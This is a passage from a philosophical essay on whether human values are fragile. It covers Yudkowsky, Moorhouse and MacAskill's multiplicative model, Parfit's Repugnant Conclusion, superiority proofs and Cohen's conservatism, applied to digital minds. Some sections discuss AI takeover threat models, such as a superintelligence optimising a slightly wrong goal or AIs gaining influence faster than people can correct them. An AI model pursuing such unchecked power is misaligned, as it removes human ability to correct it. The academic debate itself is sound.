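Critics sometimes overlook the limits Yudkowsky set on his claim. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. He also said he would welcome a future unlike the present, with a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he can't empathise with, trade goods he can't imagine, and have life stories he could never understand. He expects such a future if things go right.

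Yudkowsky wants these beings to inherit human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. People who came to reject slavery, for example, changed their morals by appealing to standards of fairness and sympathy that many of them already held. Descendants who keep such standards could revise their morals a great deal and still be humanity's heirs. Yudkowsky thinks that change without any such standard has no direction and will almost certainly not be an improvement.

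He says a good civilisation needs conscious beings who enjoy their lives, don't repeat one experience endlessly, care about things beyond their own pleasant feelings, and learn, discover and choose freely. He does not require human bodies, *Homo sapiens*, or any existing language or art. Of the five parts of humanity distinguished earlier, his argument mainly supports preserving dispositions to care, and only some of those. If the successors are conscious, curious and kind, it gives little support to someone who fears the end of biological humanity.

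### Multiplying instead of adding

*Value is Fragile* gives no general account of why one missing part should spoil the others. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest a simple explanation, that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A very low score on any factor would then greatly reduce the total.

In their toy model, a future's value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean score on each is 1/2, but the mean value of a future is only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and one better than 999 in every 1,000 is worth about 0.48.

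The effect is easiest to see by comparing two particular futures:

| Future | Scores on the five factors | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Perfect except for one thing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

If the factors multiply, the first future is worth about twelve times as much as the second. If they add, the second is 90% as good as the first, and most people would hardly worry about choosing between them. Whether the factors multiply or add also determines how common good futures are. If a good future must be worth at least half as much as the one-in-a-thousand future, scored the same way, about 1.5% of futures are good when the factors multiply and about 69% are when they add.

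A great deal therefore depends on whether value multiplies. Moorhouse and MacAskill appeal to individual lives, such as that of someone who has money, friends and physical health but suffers from severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to that of an average person than to that of the most fortunate. The example is plausible because depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else. But a woman who has never cared for music, and whose life is otherwise full, misses one pleasure and keeps the rest, so in her case value seems to add rather than multiply.

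Some factors probably multiply the value of the future, while others add to it. Consciousness seems to multiply, since without it nobody enjoys friendships or discoveries, whereas a taste for spicy food seems to add. This would explain why some losses would ruin the future and others wouldn't. But it also means that showing that people value something isn't enough to tell whether losing it would ruin the future.

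The model's results also depend on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to protect autonomy may also be good at protecting diversity and happiness. If all five factors rose and fell together, the mean future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would reach half of the one-in-a-thousand score. The model shows how value could be fragile, but its numbers are not forecasts.

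### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best that humanity could achieve, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. They give extinction with no valuable successor a value of 0, and a future at the very top of what is achievable a value of 1. They define the values in between using gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

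They test these views on what they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. An easygoing person would say that this future is nearly as good as possible. On the total view, which is fussy, it achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because it fits inside one solar system. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would reach only a 20-billionth of the best achievable value.

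A view can avoid this by capping how much value humanity can add, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most such views are fussy in a different way. Suppose the good things in the future count only up to a cap, the bad things count separately, and common-sense utopia already gets at least halfway to the cap. Then a civilisation that filled every galaxy and made almost everything go well could still fail to be mostly great, because it would be so large that a tiny fraction of it might contain a solar system's worth of misery.

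Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling produces an easygoing view with strange implications. A million galaxies of good and a million of bad would cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one happy solar system to that future would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

A future with digital minds could satisfy nearly everyone in it and still go badly wrong in several ways. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds might be far worse off than they could have been. If digital minds get full voting rights instead, they might soon outnumber human voters and control most of society. On some views that give special importance to human values, that would lose almost everything worthwhile. Or people might fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have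 no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist would approve, but someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge also make a life go well might see an almost total loss. If the future kept friendship and knowledge and built fewer happiness machines, the hedonist would see a tremendous waste. There is often no safe option that is acceptable on all reasonable views.

Fussiness doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim, though, because a future can fall far short of the best and still be superb. The total view gives common-sense utopia a score very close to 0, but nobody would call that world ruined, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures of this kind would be wonderful in absolute terms. If the best future is a trillion times better than the present world, then a future worth 5% of the best is still fifty billion times better than the present. Yudkowsky had in mind dull, pointless futures whose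 loss nobody would mourn. To show that losing one value leads to such a future, one has to show that little of worth would remain, not just that the future would be much worse than the best possible one.

### How large a mistake it takes

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has questioned how fragile value is. The standard examples of this fragility all leave out some value completely, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. Machines that learn from examples rarely make that sort of mistake and tend to get everything roughly right. Grace expects a slightly wrong picture of a good future learned by a machine to be much less disastrous than a hand-written list that is missing a value.

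In the product, an omitted value is a factor near 0, and a slightly wrong one might be a factor of 0.9. Five factors of 0.9 still leave 59% of the value, which favours Grace, but only if there are few factors. If there are fifty, as Frankena's list suggests there might be, factors of 0.9 leave about half of one percent, and factors of 0.99 leave about 60%. The loss from small errors therefore depends on how many factors there are, which nobody knows.

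Losing one human value may be more like changing a recipe than misdialling a phone number, which is the comparison made on LessWrong. Dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the intended person, but phone numbers are arbitrary, and neighbouring numbers have nothing in common. With a recipe, the result depends on which ingredient is reduced and by how much. Bread is disappointing without salt and can't be made without flour, but slightly too little of either makes hardly any difference.

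The best reply to Grace is that a slightly wrong goal may match human values across ordinary life but stop matching them when a superintelligent machine searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one that scores highest. Carlsmith discusses this problem in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) under the name "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Among the fruit on a market stall, for example, the sweeter pieces usually taste better, so a shopper who picks the sweetest will do well. But a chemist who searches all possible substances for the sweetest will find something that nobody would want to eat.

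Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. Someone would still have to explain when and why the two goals would lead to different outcomes, and he notes that the argument depends on extreme optimisation. If a machine made only modest improvements to a city, a roughly right goal would still give roughly right results.

Grace also asks how quickly such a machine would take control. If AIs gain influence slowly, people can notice and fix mistakes, so the outcome depends on whether they can do so faster than the AIs' influence grows. This is a strong argument against the scenario in which a single machine takes over the world and fixes its values permanently, but it is weaker if people lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, or if the change also removes their wish to object.

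### Whether ordinary descendants would fail the test

Hanson objects that the argument applies to far more than AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he observes that human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, people's descendants will soon have values very unlike those of people today, even if nobody builds AI.

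In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody can predict what a trained machine will want once it is powerful, and that such machines would be very unlikely to create anything of value. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responded that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by training or selection, so it would imply that future humans will also be joyless and will kill anyone weaker. He concludes that something is wrong with the argument, and suggests that joy is probably common among minds.

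Grace answers the comparison with ordinary descendants by distinguishing tastes from deeper values. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, recounts a debate in which Grace told Hanson that she enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy a different food, but wouldn't want to lose the underlying value of eating food she likes. History may have changed many such tastes but few of the deeper values. When Hanson asked what change would worry her, she suggested AIs that just want to make a profit, and he replied that people already want profit. But a shopkeeper who wants profit also wants to see her children and hear a good joke. The desire for profit is dangerous mainly in a mind that has no other desires.

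The disagreement seems to depend on what has kept human values stable so far. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat cultural change as minor because they think DNA matters much more. If shared biology has kept the important values stable, the past is some reassurance about unedited ems, which copy human brains, but very little about heavily edited ems or AI successors. If culture shapes values as deeply as Hanson believes, people's values have already changed enormously without life becoming worthless, and Yudkowsky's case is weaker for every kind of mind.

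Another response accepts Hanson's comparison but draws the opposite lesson. A comment in *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* argues that earlier humans did not endorse the drift in values that came after them. People may have reason to resist change even if it is normal. Hanson also worries about some kinds of change. In *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview from The Trajectory, he warns that humanity is losing abilities to adapt that once made civilisations robust.

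But resisting all change would have been a disaster in the past. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims did not see these things as wrong. A society that had made its values permanent two thousand years ago would have kept slavery. Yudkowsky can accept this because the descendants he hopes for inherit both their morals and the means of revising them. This history is a serious problem for anyone who infers from the fragility of human values that changing nothing is safest.

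### Whether people would ruin the future for one another

Carlsmith argues that supporters of the extremal Goodhart argument should also be alarmed by the values of other human beings. They hold that the future becomes worthless if something powerful enough pursues a slightly wrong set of values, and their argument sets no limit on how small the difference can be.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeats the best experience forever, or with one in which people live in experience machines, two of the futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless. If they would still hold those views after careful reflection, they are in effect paperclip machines from Yudkowsky's point of view. Philosophical allies can also want very different futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, give to the same charities in everyday life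 as negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Even two classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about the best kind of pleasure, and each would then fill the galaxies with something the other considers second-rate. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that a person should trust only herself as she is at this moment, since her values shift a little whenever she reads a book or falls in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and points out that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks that a great many people, given such power, would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips.

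A defender of fragility could say that people's values would converge if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. It might be true of some disputes. For example, many people who say they would enter an experience machine may change their minds when they imagine their children inside one. But it is hard to see what would make a committed negative utilitarian and a committed hedonist agree.

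Treating value as a product of factors supports a more modest defence. Two people can disagree about how much weight to give beauty or adventure and still each leave room for both. If one of them ruled, the other would lose something on several factors, but none would fall to nearly nothing. By this standard, most human disagreements are survivable. Yudkowsky's disagreement with someone who doesn't care at all about contact with reality is an exception, because that person would let a factor Yudkowsky considers essential fall to zero. We then learn less about AI from this case than about a real moral dispute among humans.

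Carlsmith answers that nobody should have that much power. People have never shared a single set of values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and the strength of others prevent anyone from remaking the world alone. He adds that having many powerful agents isn't enough. A world divided between machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks would be more varied than a world of paperclips, but hardly better. Those who care about good things need enough power to protect them, but not all of it. If he is right, the danger comes from combining slightly wrong values with enormous, unchecked power, and a society of many digital minds that limit one another could tolerate far more difference than Yudkowsky suggests.

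### Which trades the argument rules out

A refusal based on fragility is still a form of weighing, so it allows any loss that leaves the total higher.

Suppose the value of a digital society is its happiness multiplied by its variety, which stand at 0.6 and 0.9. If its members could raise happiness to 0.8 by letting variety fall to 0.8, the value would rise from 0.54 to 0.64, and they should accept. If perfect happiness required variety to fall to 0.05, the value would drop to 0.05, and they should refuse. Losing envy, a particular style of music or the human body might turn out to be like the small reduction in variety, so the argument doesn't justify keeping them regardless of what could be gained by giving them up.

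The second refusal also depends on happiness being capped at 1. Population size has no such limit. If it is another factor in the product, then twenty times as many people would make up for a twentyfold loss in variety, and digital minds may be easy enough to copy to make that possible. When the factors are simply multiplied, a large enough population can make up for any loss that doesn't reduce another factor to exactly zero. Someone who thinks that no number of blissful, nearly identical minds could make up for the lost variety must therefore go beyond fragility and believe that some goods are superior to others, so that no amount of the lesser good can replace them.

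## Whether some goods cannot be made up for by any amount of others

On the total view, enough of any good can make up for the loss of a fixed amount of any other. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compared two imagined worlds to show what this implies. In the first, ten billion people have wonderful lives. In the second, a far larger population never suffers but has nothing to enjoy except potatoes and muzak (bland background music), so their lives are barely worth living. If each life is worth 100 in the first world and 1 in the second, the second has the greater total once it has more than a trillion people. In the same way, a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each can hold more milk than a few full bottles.

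This result, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, is that however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He thought nobody could face such a choice in practice, because the world's resources are limited. Digital minds make such a choice less remote. If a simple, mildly contented mind needed less than a hundredth of the hardware of a human-like one, a society could, on the figures above, raise its total wellbeing by replacing its human-like minds with simple ones.

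Judging worlds by their average wellbeing avoids this conclusion but leads to others that are just as odd. Parfit points out that it might then be best if only the people of the best-off nation, perhaps the Norwegians, had children.

Parfit also considers a similar choice within one life. A person could live for another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or live forever on muzak and potatoes, which he calls the Drab Eternity. He would prefer the century and thinks that no amount of the drab life could be as good for him, even though each day of it would be worth living. This conflicts with the view that the value of enough such days must eventually exceed that of the century. An em might face nearly this choice if she could afford to run either her full mind for a century or a much simpler one forever.

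Many people would, like Parfit, give up their own later days for the century. The choice between worlds is harder because someone who picks the smaller world decides that trillions of others will never exist, and people disagree about whether that is a loss at all.

### Losing Mozart, then Haydn

Parfit suggested a view he called Perfectionism to resist the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a change is for the worse if one of the best things in life is lost, even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. The best things include the best kinds of creative activity and aesthetic experience, and the best relationships between people.

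He turned to this view because rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which can also be reached through a series of changes that each look like improvements. Some of the changes make everyone who exists better off and add a great many people whose lives are less good but well worth living. The others take a little from the best-off people, who might fall from level 105 to 104, and give far more to an equally large group at level 45. Anyone who rejects such a transfer seems to claim that the best-off people matter most. But if the changes continue for long enough, the only good things left in anyone's life are muzak and potatoes.

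Parfit then supposes that the world loses Mozart's music in the first transfer, Haydn's in the second, Venice in the third and Verona in the fourth. A perfectionist can reject the first transfer because of what the world would lose, without giving the best-off people any special importance. Those people might hardly notice the change, since extra performances of Haydn could nearly make up for their loss of Mozart.

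The perfectionist has to object early in the series. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and the next transfer would leave only a worse one. Parfit thinks nobody could plausibly defend withholding great benefits from the worst-off people to save a bad performance.

Suppose the managers of a society of a trillion ems could run a thousand times as many by removing the parts of each mind that respond to music and form deep friendships. On the total view, they should do it if each mind keeps more than a thousandth of its wellbeing. A perfectionist would refuse. Archiving every score and recording would not change the perfectionist's answer, because the best things on Parfit's list are experiences and activities.

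But the perfectionist's objection weakens if the managers leave one town of ems unedited, because the best things would still exist there. Parfit found the world of muzak and potatoes less repugnant if each person had one of the best experiences once in their life. So perfectionism can require a society to keep some minds that love music while allowing almost every mind to lose that love.

Parfit raised two objections to his own view, Perfectionism, and admitted that it seemed to him "at times, crazy". One objection is that preventing great suffering can't rank wholly below preserving the best things. If saving Mozart's music meant leaving millions of people in agony, most people would give up the music. Parfit set this problem aside because the worlds in his argument contain no great suffering. A digital future might contain a great deal, for example if employers made copies of a compliant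 worker to create the exploited underclass that Bostrom and Shulman describe. Anyone who applies Perfectionism to such a future has to weigh the best things against suffering and say how much suffering would have to be prevented to justify losing one of them.

The other objection is that good things lie on a fairly smooth scale. Cardinal Newman, a Victorian theologian, held that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least sin, which makes some sense because pain and sin are such different kinds of thing. Mozart and muzak are connected by small steps, though they may seem just as far apart. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to see where on this scale a good could be so much better than the next that no amount of the next could replace it.

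### A chain of small steps

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, make the problem precise by distinguishing two relations. One good is strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if enough units of it are better than any number of units of the other. For example, Mozart is strongly superior to muzak if one evening of Mozart is better than any number of evenings of muzak, but only weakly superior if it takes a thousand evenings of Mozart to be better than any number of evenings of muzak.

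Most goods are not superior to their alternatives in either sense. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would probably change her mind if the trip to Copenhagen lasted long enough.

In an earlier paper, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, proved that weak superiority can't arise gradually. Suppose that a thousand evenings of Mozart are better than any number of evenings of muzak, and that Haydn comes somewhere between them. There are two possibilities:

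1. No number of evenings of Haydn is as good as the thousand evenings of Mozart. Mozart is then weakly superior to Haydn.
2. Some number of evenings of Haydn, say five thousand, is at least as good as the thousand evenings of Mozart. Those five thousand evenings must then also be better than any number of evenings of muzak, so Haydn is weakly superior to muzak.

In the second case, one can place another composer between Haydn and muzak and repeat the reasoning. However long the chain is, and however similar its adjacent members are, at least one member must be weakly superior to the next.

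Strong superiority is different, because it can hold between the ends of a chain without holding between any two neighbours. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods, worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further unit adds half as much value as the one before:

| Good | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Limit that no number of units can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
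| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One unit of the first good, worth 5, is better than any number of units of the third, which together are never worth more than 4. But enough units of the second good are better than one unit of the first, and enough units of the third are better than one unit of the second. Each good is still weakly superior to the next, because two units of it are better than any number of units of the next. Two units of the first are worth 7.5, and the second never totals more than 6. Two units of the second are worth 4.5, and the third never totals more than 4. The example also shows that a superior good need not have infinite value. Infinite value would cause trouble whenever a loss is only a risk.

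Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what to conclude. One possible conclusion is that superiority doesn't exist, because enough of a slightly worse good could always make up for the loss of a better one. The other is that weak superiority is less drastic than it sounds and can hold between goods that differ only slightly. The second conclusion seems natural in the table, but only because the value of extra units runs out.

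The value of extra lives may not run out in the same way. Parfit (2016) objects in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that the badness of extra lives full of suffering never diminishes, and that it would be arbitrary to treat good lives differently. His objection is strong when the lives belong to distinct people, but weaker for a billion ems who all live the same perfect afternoon, since many people would doubt that the billionth run adds as much as the first.

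The proof creates a difficulty for anyone who would never trade away the human love of music. Suppose engineers could remove it from ems in a thousand edits, each too small for an em to notice. If enough ems with the full capacity are better than any number with none, then for at least one of those edits, enough ems from just before it must be better than any number from just after it. A defender of superiority has to accept that such an edit exists, even without knowing which one it is.

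### Goods that compare only roughly

Parfit's later answer was that many things can't be compared precisely, even by someone who knows all the facts. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either. If they had been, a slightly greater composer than Bach would have been a greater genius than Einstein, and that doesn't seem true. Parfit calls such things "imprecisely equally good".

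This kind of equality isn't transitive. A woman's life as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than her life as a doctor, which might be no worse than her life as a slightly more successful writer. But she would still be worse off as the fairly successful writer than as the more successful one.

Parfit used this to defend what he called the Imprecise Lexical View. On this view, every life worth living adds value, and the value added does not diminish as the number of lives grows, but enough lives of high quality are still better than any number of lives that are much less good in certain ways. He imagined people who stop developing at the age of 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to newborn babies. The best adult lives need not be superior to the best lives of people who stop at 12, nor those to the best lives of people who stop at 11. But the best adult lives are superior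 to any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures. The value of development fades gradually, through broad ranges in which neither life is better, rather than disappearing at a particular age.

The same reasoning could apply to the ems who lose music in a thousand edits, since their managers wouldn't have to find one decisive edit. But part of the difficulty remains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a weaker result that doesn't require every pair of goods to be comparable. They show that any such chain must contain two neighbouring goods such that, for some amount of the first, no amount of the second is better. Parfit accepts this, so he has to say that at some point, a barely noticeable loss in each mind would not make a society better even if it allowed the population to grow a billionfold.

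A harder test comes from what Parfit calls the Up Down Argument, which compares three worlds:

| World | Population and quality of life |
|---|---|
| A | *N* people at level 100 |
| Alpha | *N* people at level 200, and a million times as many at level 1 |
| Y | As many people as in Alpha, all at level 2 |

Alpha seems better than A, because it contains *N* people who are much better off than anyone in A, and the others all have lives worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, because its people have about twice as much wellbeing in total and share it equally. So Y should be better than A. That conclusion is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

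Parfit denies that Y is better than Alpha. Nobody in Y has art, science, deep love or friendship, and some versions of Y contain only beings like toddlers who never develop. He leaves open whether someone who had to choose between Alpha and Y should choose Y to benefit the many people who are worst off, even though Y would be the worse world.

Parfit finds it harder to answer a version with smaller differences. Suppose that *N* people are at level 101 and a million times as many are at level 95. A change would bring everyone to level 99, so the first group would lose two points each and the much larger group would gain four each. To avoid reaching a world of muzak and potatoes through a series of such changes, Parfit has to say that this change isn't an improvement and that the two worlds are only imprecisely equally good. He admits that this is implausible, but considers it less implausible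 than the Repugnant Conclusion.

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that the values Parfit has in mind may not conflict here. People may rise from 95 to 99 because they get more and better art and friendship, which would improve the quality of most lives as well as the total. He adds that any doubt about whether a small loss to one person outweighs a similar or larger gain to another should disappear as more people gain. Parfit's reply requires the doubt to persist almost indefinitely, even with a million people gaining for every one who loses.

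### Bad lives with wonderful things in them

Perfectionism also assumes that lives barely worth living lack the best things. In *Repugnance and Perfection*, Venkatesh (2020) gives several counterexamples. One, which the philosopher Simon Beard suggested, is a life like Job's in the Bible. Job has love, prosperity and honour, then suffers for so long that his life as a whole is only just worth living. A life like Cinderella's has the misery first. In another example, people have the same art and friendships as anyone else, but a constant, irritating pain spoils most of the pleasure.

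A vast population of tormented, brilliant people would contain more of the best things than ten billion happy people. Venkatesh argues that it would probably contain better ones too, because artists learn from one another, so a thousand times as many composers as good as Bach would write better music as well as more of it. Perfectionism therefore counts against a vast population with drab lives but in favour of one with tormented, brilliant lives. Venkatesh notes that Beard reached a similar conclusion by slightly different arguments, and that Perfectionism therefore can't prevent every version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

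In a digital society, a perfectionist might therefore prefer an enormous population of gifted, exhausted em musicians to a smaller population of happy ones. One way to avoid this is to give suffering special weight too, so that enough of it can outweigh even the best things. That also answers Parfit's own worry about suffering, but it means the best things could be given up to relieve enough misery.

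Arrhenius thinks that anyone who accepts the version of the conclusion with tormented lives must also accept the drab one. If a vast population of tormented lives is better than the ten billion happy people, an equally large population of drab lives seems better still, since each life is slightly better for the person who lives it. The drab population must then also be better than the ten billion. A perfectionist can answer that a world can be better for everyone in it and still be worse, because it contains no art or love. This is consistent, but it separates the value of a world from the good of the people who live there, which many people will find hard to accept.

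### Outrage at the trade

The case for superiority relies heavily on how repugnant people find certain trades, so it matters what causes that reaction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied it in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Some participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay $1 million for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the money on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. Others read that only one liver was available and he had to choose which of two sick boys would get it. Tetlock calls the first choice a "taboo trade-off", because it sets something sacred against money, and the second a "tragic trade-off", because both sides are sacred. The experimenters also varied which option the administrator chose, and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

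Participants judged the decision-maker more harshly when he faced the taboo trade-off, between a boy and money, than when he had to choose between two boys. They thought better of him for taking a long time to choose between the two boys, but worse of him for taking a long time to choose between a boy and money, even if he decided to save the boy.

Caplan's horror at Hanson's ratings may have a similar source. Hanson put a figure of 0.1 on the end of biological humanity, and someone could be offended that he gave it a number at all, whether or not the number was too low. People reasonably distrust a friend who works out how much money he would take to end the friendship, even if he decides to keep it.

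But disapproval of a person who considers a trade is weak evidence that no gain could justify the trade. The hospital could also save lives by spending the million dollars on better equipment. If the story named the children this would save, the choice would seem tragic instead of taboo, even though the value of the boy's life would be the same. In related work, Tetlock found that some people who opposed a market in human organs became less opposed when they heard that it was the only way to save certain lives and that safeguards would protect the poor. Someone whose objection weakens when they learn what a trade would gain was already weighing gains against losses when they first objected.

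Outrage can still be useful. A society where nobody would discuss a price for human life may be safer than one where everyone would, because people with power are tempted to set the price too low. This supports a rule against making such trades, but not the claim that no gain could make up for the loss. The experiments don't refute Parfit either. He compared worlds in which nobody sells anything, so disapproval of someone who would consider the alternative can't easily explain his preference for the Century of Ecstasy.

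### Which losses superiority forbids

Even if superiority exists, it protects only the best goods. People who want to keep deep friendship can argue that no number of contented, solitary minds would make up for its loss. The same claim is much less plausible for a regional accent, a taste for spicy food or the human appendix. A person who refuses to lose any part of humanity would need a separate argument that each part is among the best goods, and for most parts there probably isn't one.

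Weak superiority also protects a sufficient amount of a good rather than every instance. If it takes a thousand communities with deep friendships to be better than any number of solitary minds, a civilisation with ten thousand such communities might accept losing one in exchange for something else. Only strong superiority makes a single instance of a good better than any amount of any lesser good, which is harder to believe about one friendship.

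Digital minds might also have goods superior to any that humans have, just as Parfit thought the best human lives are better than any number of lizards' lives spent enjoying the sun. An AI successor might follow a piece of music with ten thousand independent voices, or understand a friend's mind far more fully than any human could. If such goods were superior to human goods and the two couldn't exist together, their superiority would be a reason to give up the human ones.

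John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well would refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other. Humans can't apply this test to pleasures that their brains can't produce. An em could try if she expanded her mind gradually, and she might report that Mozart now seems to her as muzak once did. But the expansion might have changed her standards without showing her anything better, and humans would have no independent way to check.

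Even if she was right, many people would still not want human music and love to disappear to make room for something finer. They couldn't defend that reluctance by claiming that human goods are superior, because in this case the human goods would be the lesser ones.

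## Keeping what exists even when something better could replace it

People who want to keep human music and love even when something finer is available can still give as a reason that the human versions already exist. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended the conservative bias, which favours keeping valuable things over replacing them with better ones. He was a Marxist, not a political conservative, and the view he defended is about what it means to value something.

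### Valuing a thing and valuing what is in it

Cohen opposed treating valuable things, such as people and paintings, as mere containers that matter only because of the value they hold. For a classical utilitarian, a person matters as a place where happiness occurs, so a happier replacement is an improvement. Similarly, a collector who gladly swaps a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso cared only about how much beauty was on his wall, not about the Tintoretto itself.

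Cohen's argument relies on the idea of cherishing. A collector can sensibly say that he will value a painting until something better comes along. He can't decide to cherish it until something better comes along, though he may predict that his affection will end that way. The argument has three steps:

1. Anything with intrinsic value is worth cherishing.
2. To regard a thing as worth cherishing is to see a reason to regret its destruction, whatever takes its place.
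3. Someone who cares only about amounts of value never sees such a reason, because a good enough replacement leaves nothing to regret.

Cohen concludes that people are right to favour valuable things that already exist. A utilitarian will probably reject the first step of his argument. She can agree that people cherish their spouses and old houses, and be glad because such attachments make lives better, without thinking that every valuable thing deserves to be cherished. If a man loves his Tintoretto, she will advise against burning it, for his sake. Cohen would also object to burning a Tintoretto that nobody loved.

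Cohen distinguished two kinds of value that the utilitarian leaves out. A thing has particular value as the individual thing it is, beyond the amount of value it contains. It has personal value for someone because of their relation to it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a wedding dress that a bride might keep for decades. A finer dress would be no substitute, because she didn't get married in it.

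To illustrate particular value, they imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a uniquely rare material and later realised he could have made an even more beautiful statue, *Eve*, from it. He can still make *Eve*, but only by destroying *David*. Nothing will go wrong, and everyone agrees *Eve* will be better. Someone who counts only beauty should tell him to go ahead, but on Cohen's view he should leave *David* alone.

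In a second version of the case, there is enough material left over to carve *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as Michelangelo finishes *Eve*, he thinks of an even better third statue, which he could make only by destroying her. Pugh and colleagues find destroying *Eve* much easier to accept than destroying *David*. Both statues exist, so existence alone can't explain the difference. They think the reason to keep *David* is mostly its personal value, which comes from its long history with the people who have admired it.

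An ordinary maximiser might then count that history as part of *David*'s value, and keep the statue without any conservative bias. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) makes a similar, general objection that people's judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over standard accounts of value. It adds that a different case, about mirrored histories, does favour his thesis for anyone who shares his attitude.

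Cohen applied both kinds of value to humanity. One reason to preserve human beings is that they have a certain form of value, and another is that "they are us". The second reason is close to partiality to humanity. The first has an advantage over the usual claims about the special worth of human nature, because it doesn't require human nature to be the best possible or part of a natural order that people must respect. If evolution had produced very different creatures of value, the same reason would have applied to preserving their nature instead.

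But Pugh and colleagues point out that the humans who exist are particular people, and that people not yet born have no existing nature to preserve. The argument from particular value therefore applies more clearly to people now alive than to humanity as a whole. To extend it, Cohen's defenders have to treat humanity as an existing thing in its own right, as a college is more than its current members.

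### How much better the replacement must be

Cohen held that justice always overrides the conservative bias, and that a large enough gain in value can also override it, though there would still be a loss to lament. Pugh and colleagues describe a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them a puppy that would be livelier and better with the children, but they would have to put Jessie down. On Cohen's view, they have good reason to refuse. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but they should still be sad.

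Cohen declined to say how strong the bias should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against conflicting ones. Under one illustrative rule, which is not Cohen's own, we would replace an existing thing only if the new thing's value is more than *k* times the old one's, where *k* is greater than 1.

Suppose *k* is 1.5 and the rest of a woman's life is worth 100 units. The rule permits replacing her with a digital mind whose life would be worth 160 units, but not with one whose life would be worth 140, even though keeping her then gives up 40 units of value. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things that already exist.

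Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the bias similarly, as the condition *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), meaning that the gain from replacing *x* with *y* must exceed the particular value of *x*. The two rules are the same if that particular value is (*k* − 1) times the value of *x*, which is 50 units in the example.

Bader shows that such a rule can end up protecting the result of a mistake. Suppose two digital minds are available, one worth 140 and one worth 160, and only the second passes the test. If someone breaks the rule and creates the first, that mind is now protected too, so a successor would have to be worth more than 210. The rule then forbids replacing it with the mind worth 160, which was the right choice at the start. This is strange for statues but much less so for people, since few would say that a person may be killed because someone else should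 have existed instead.

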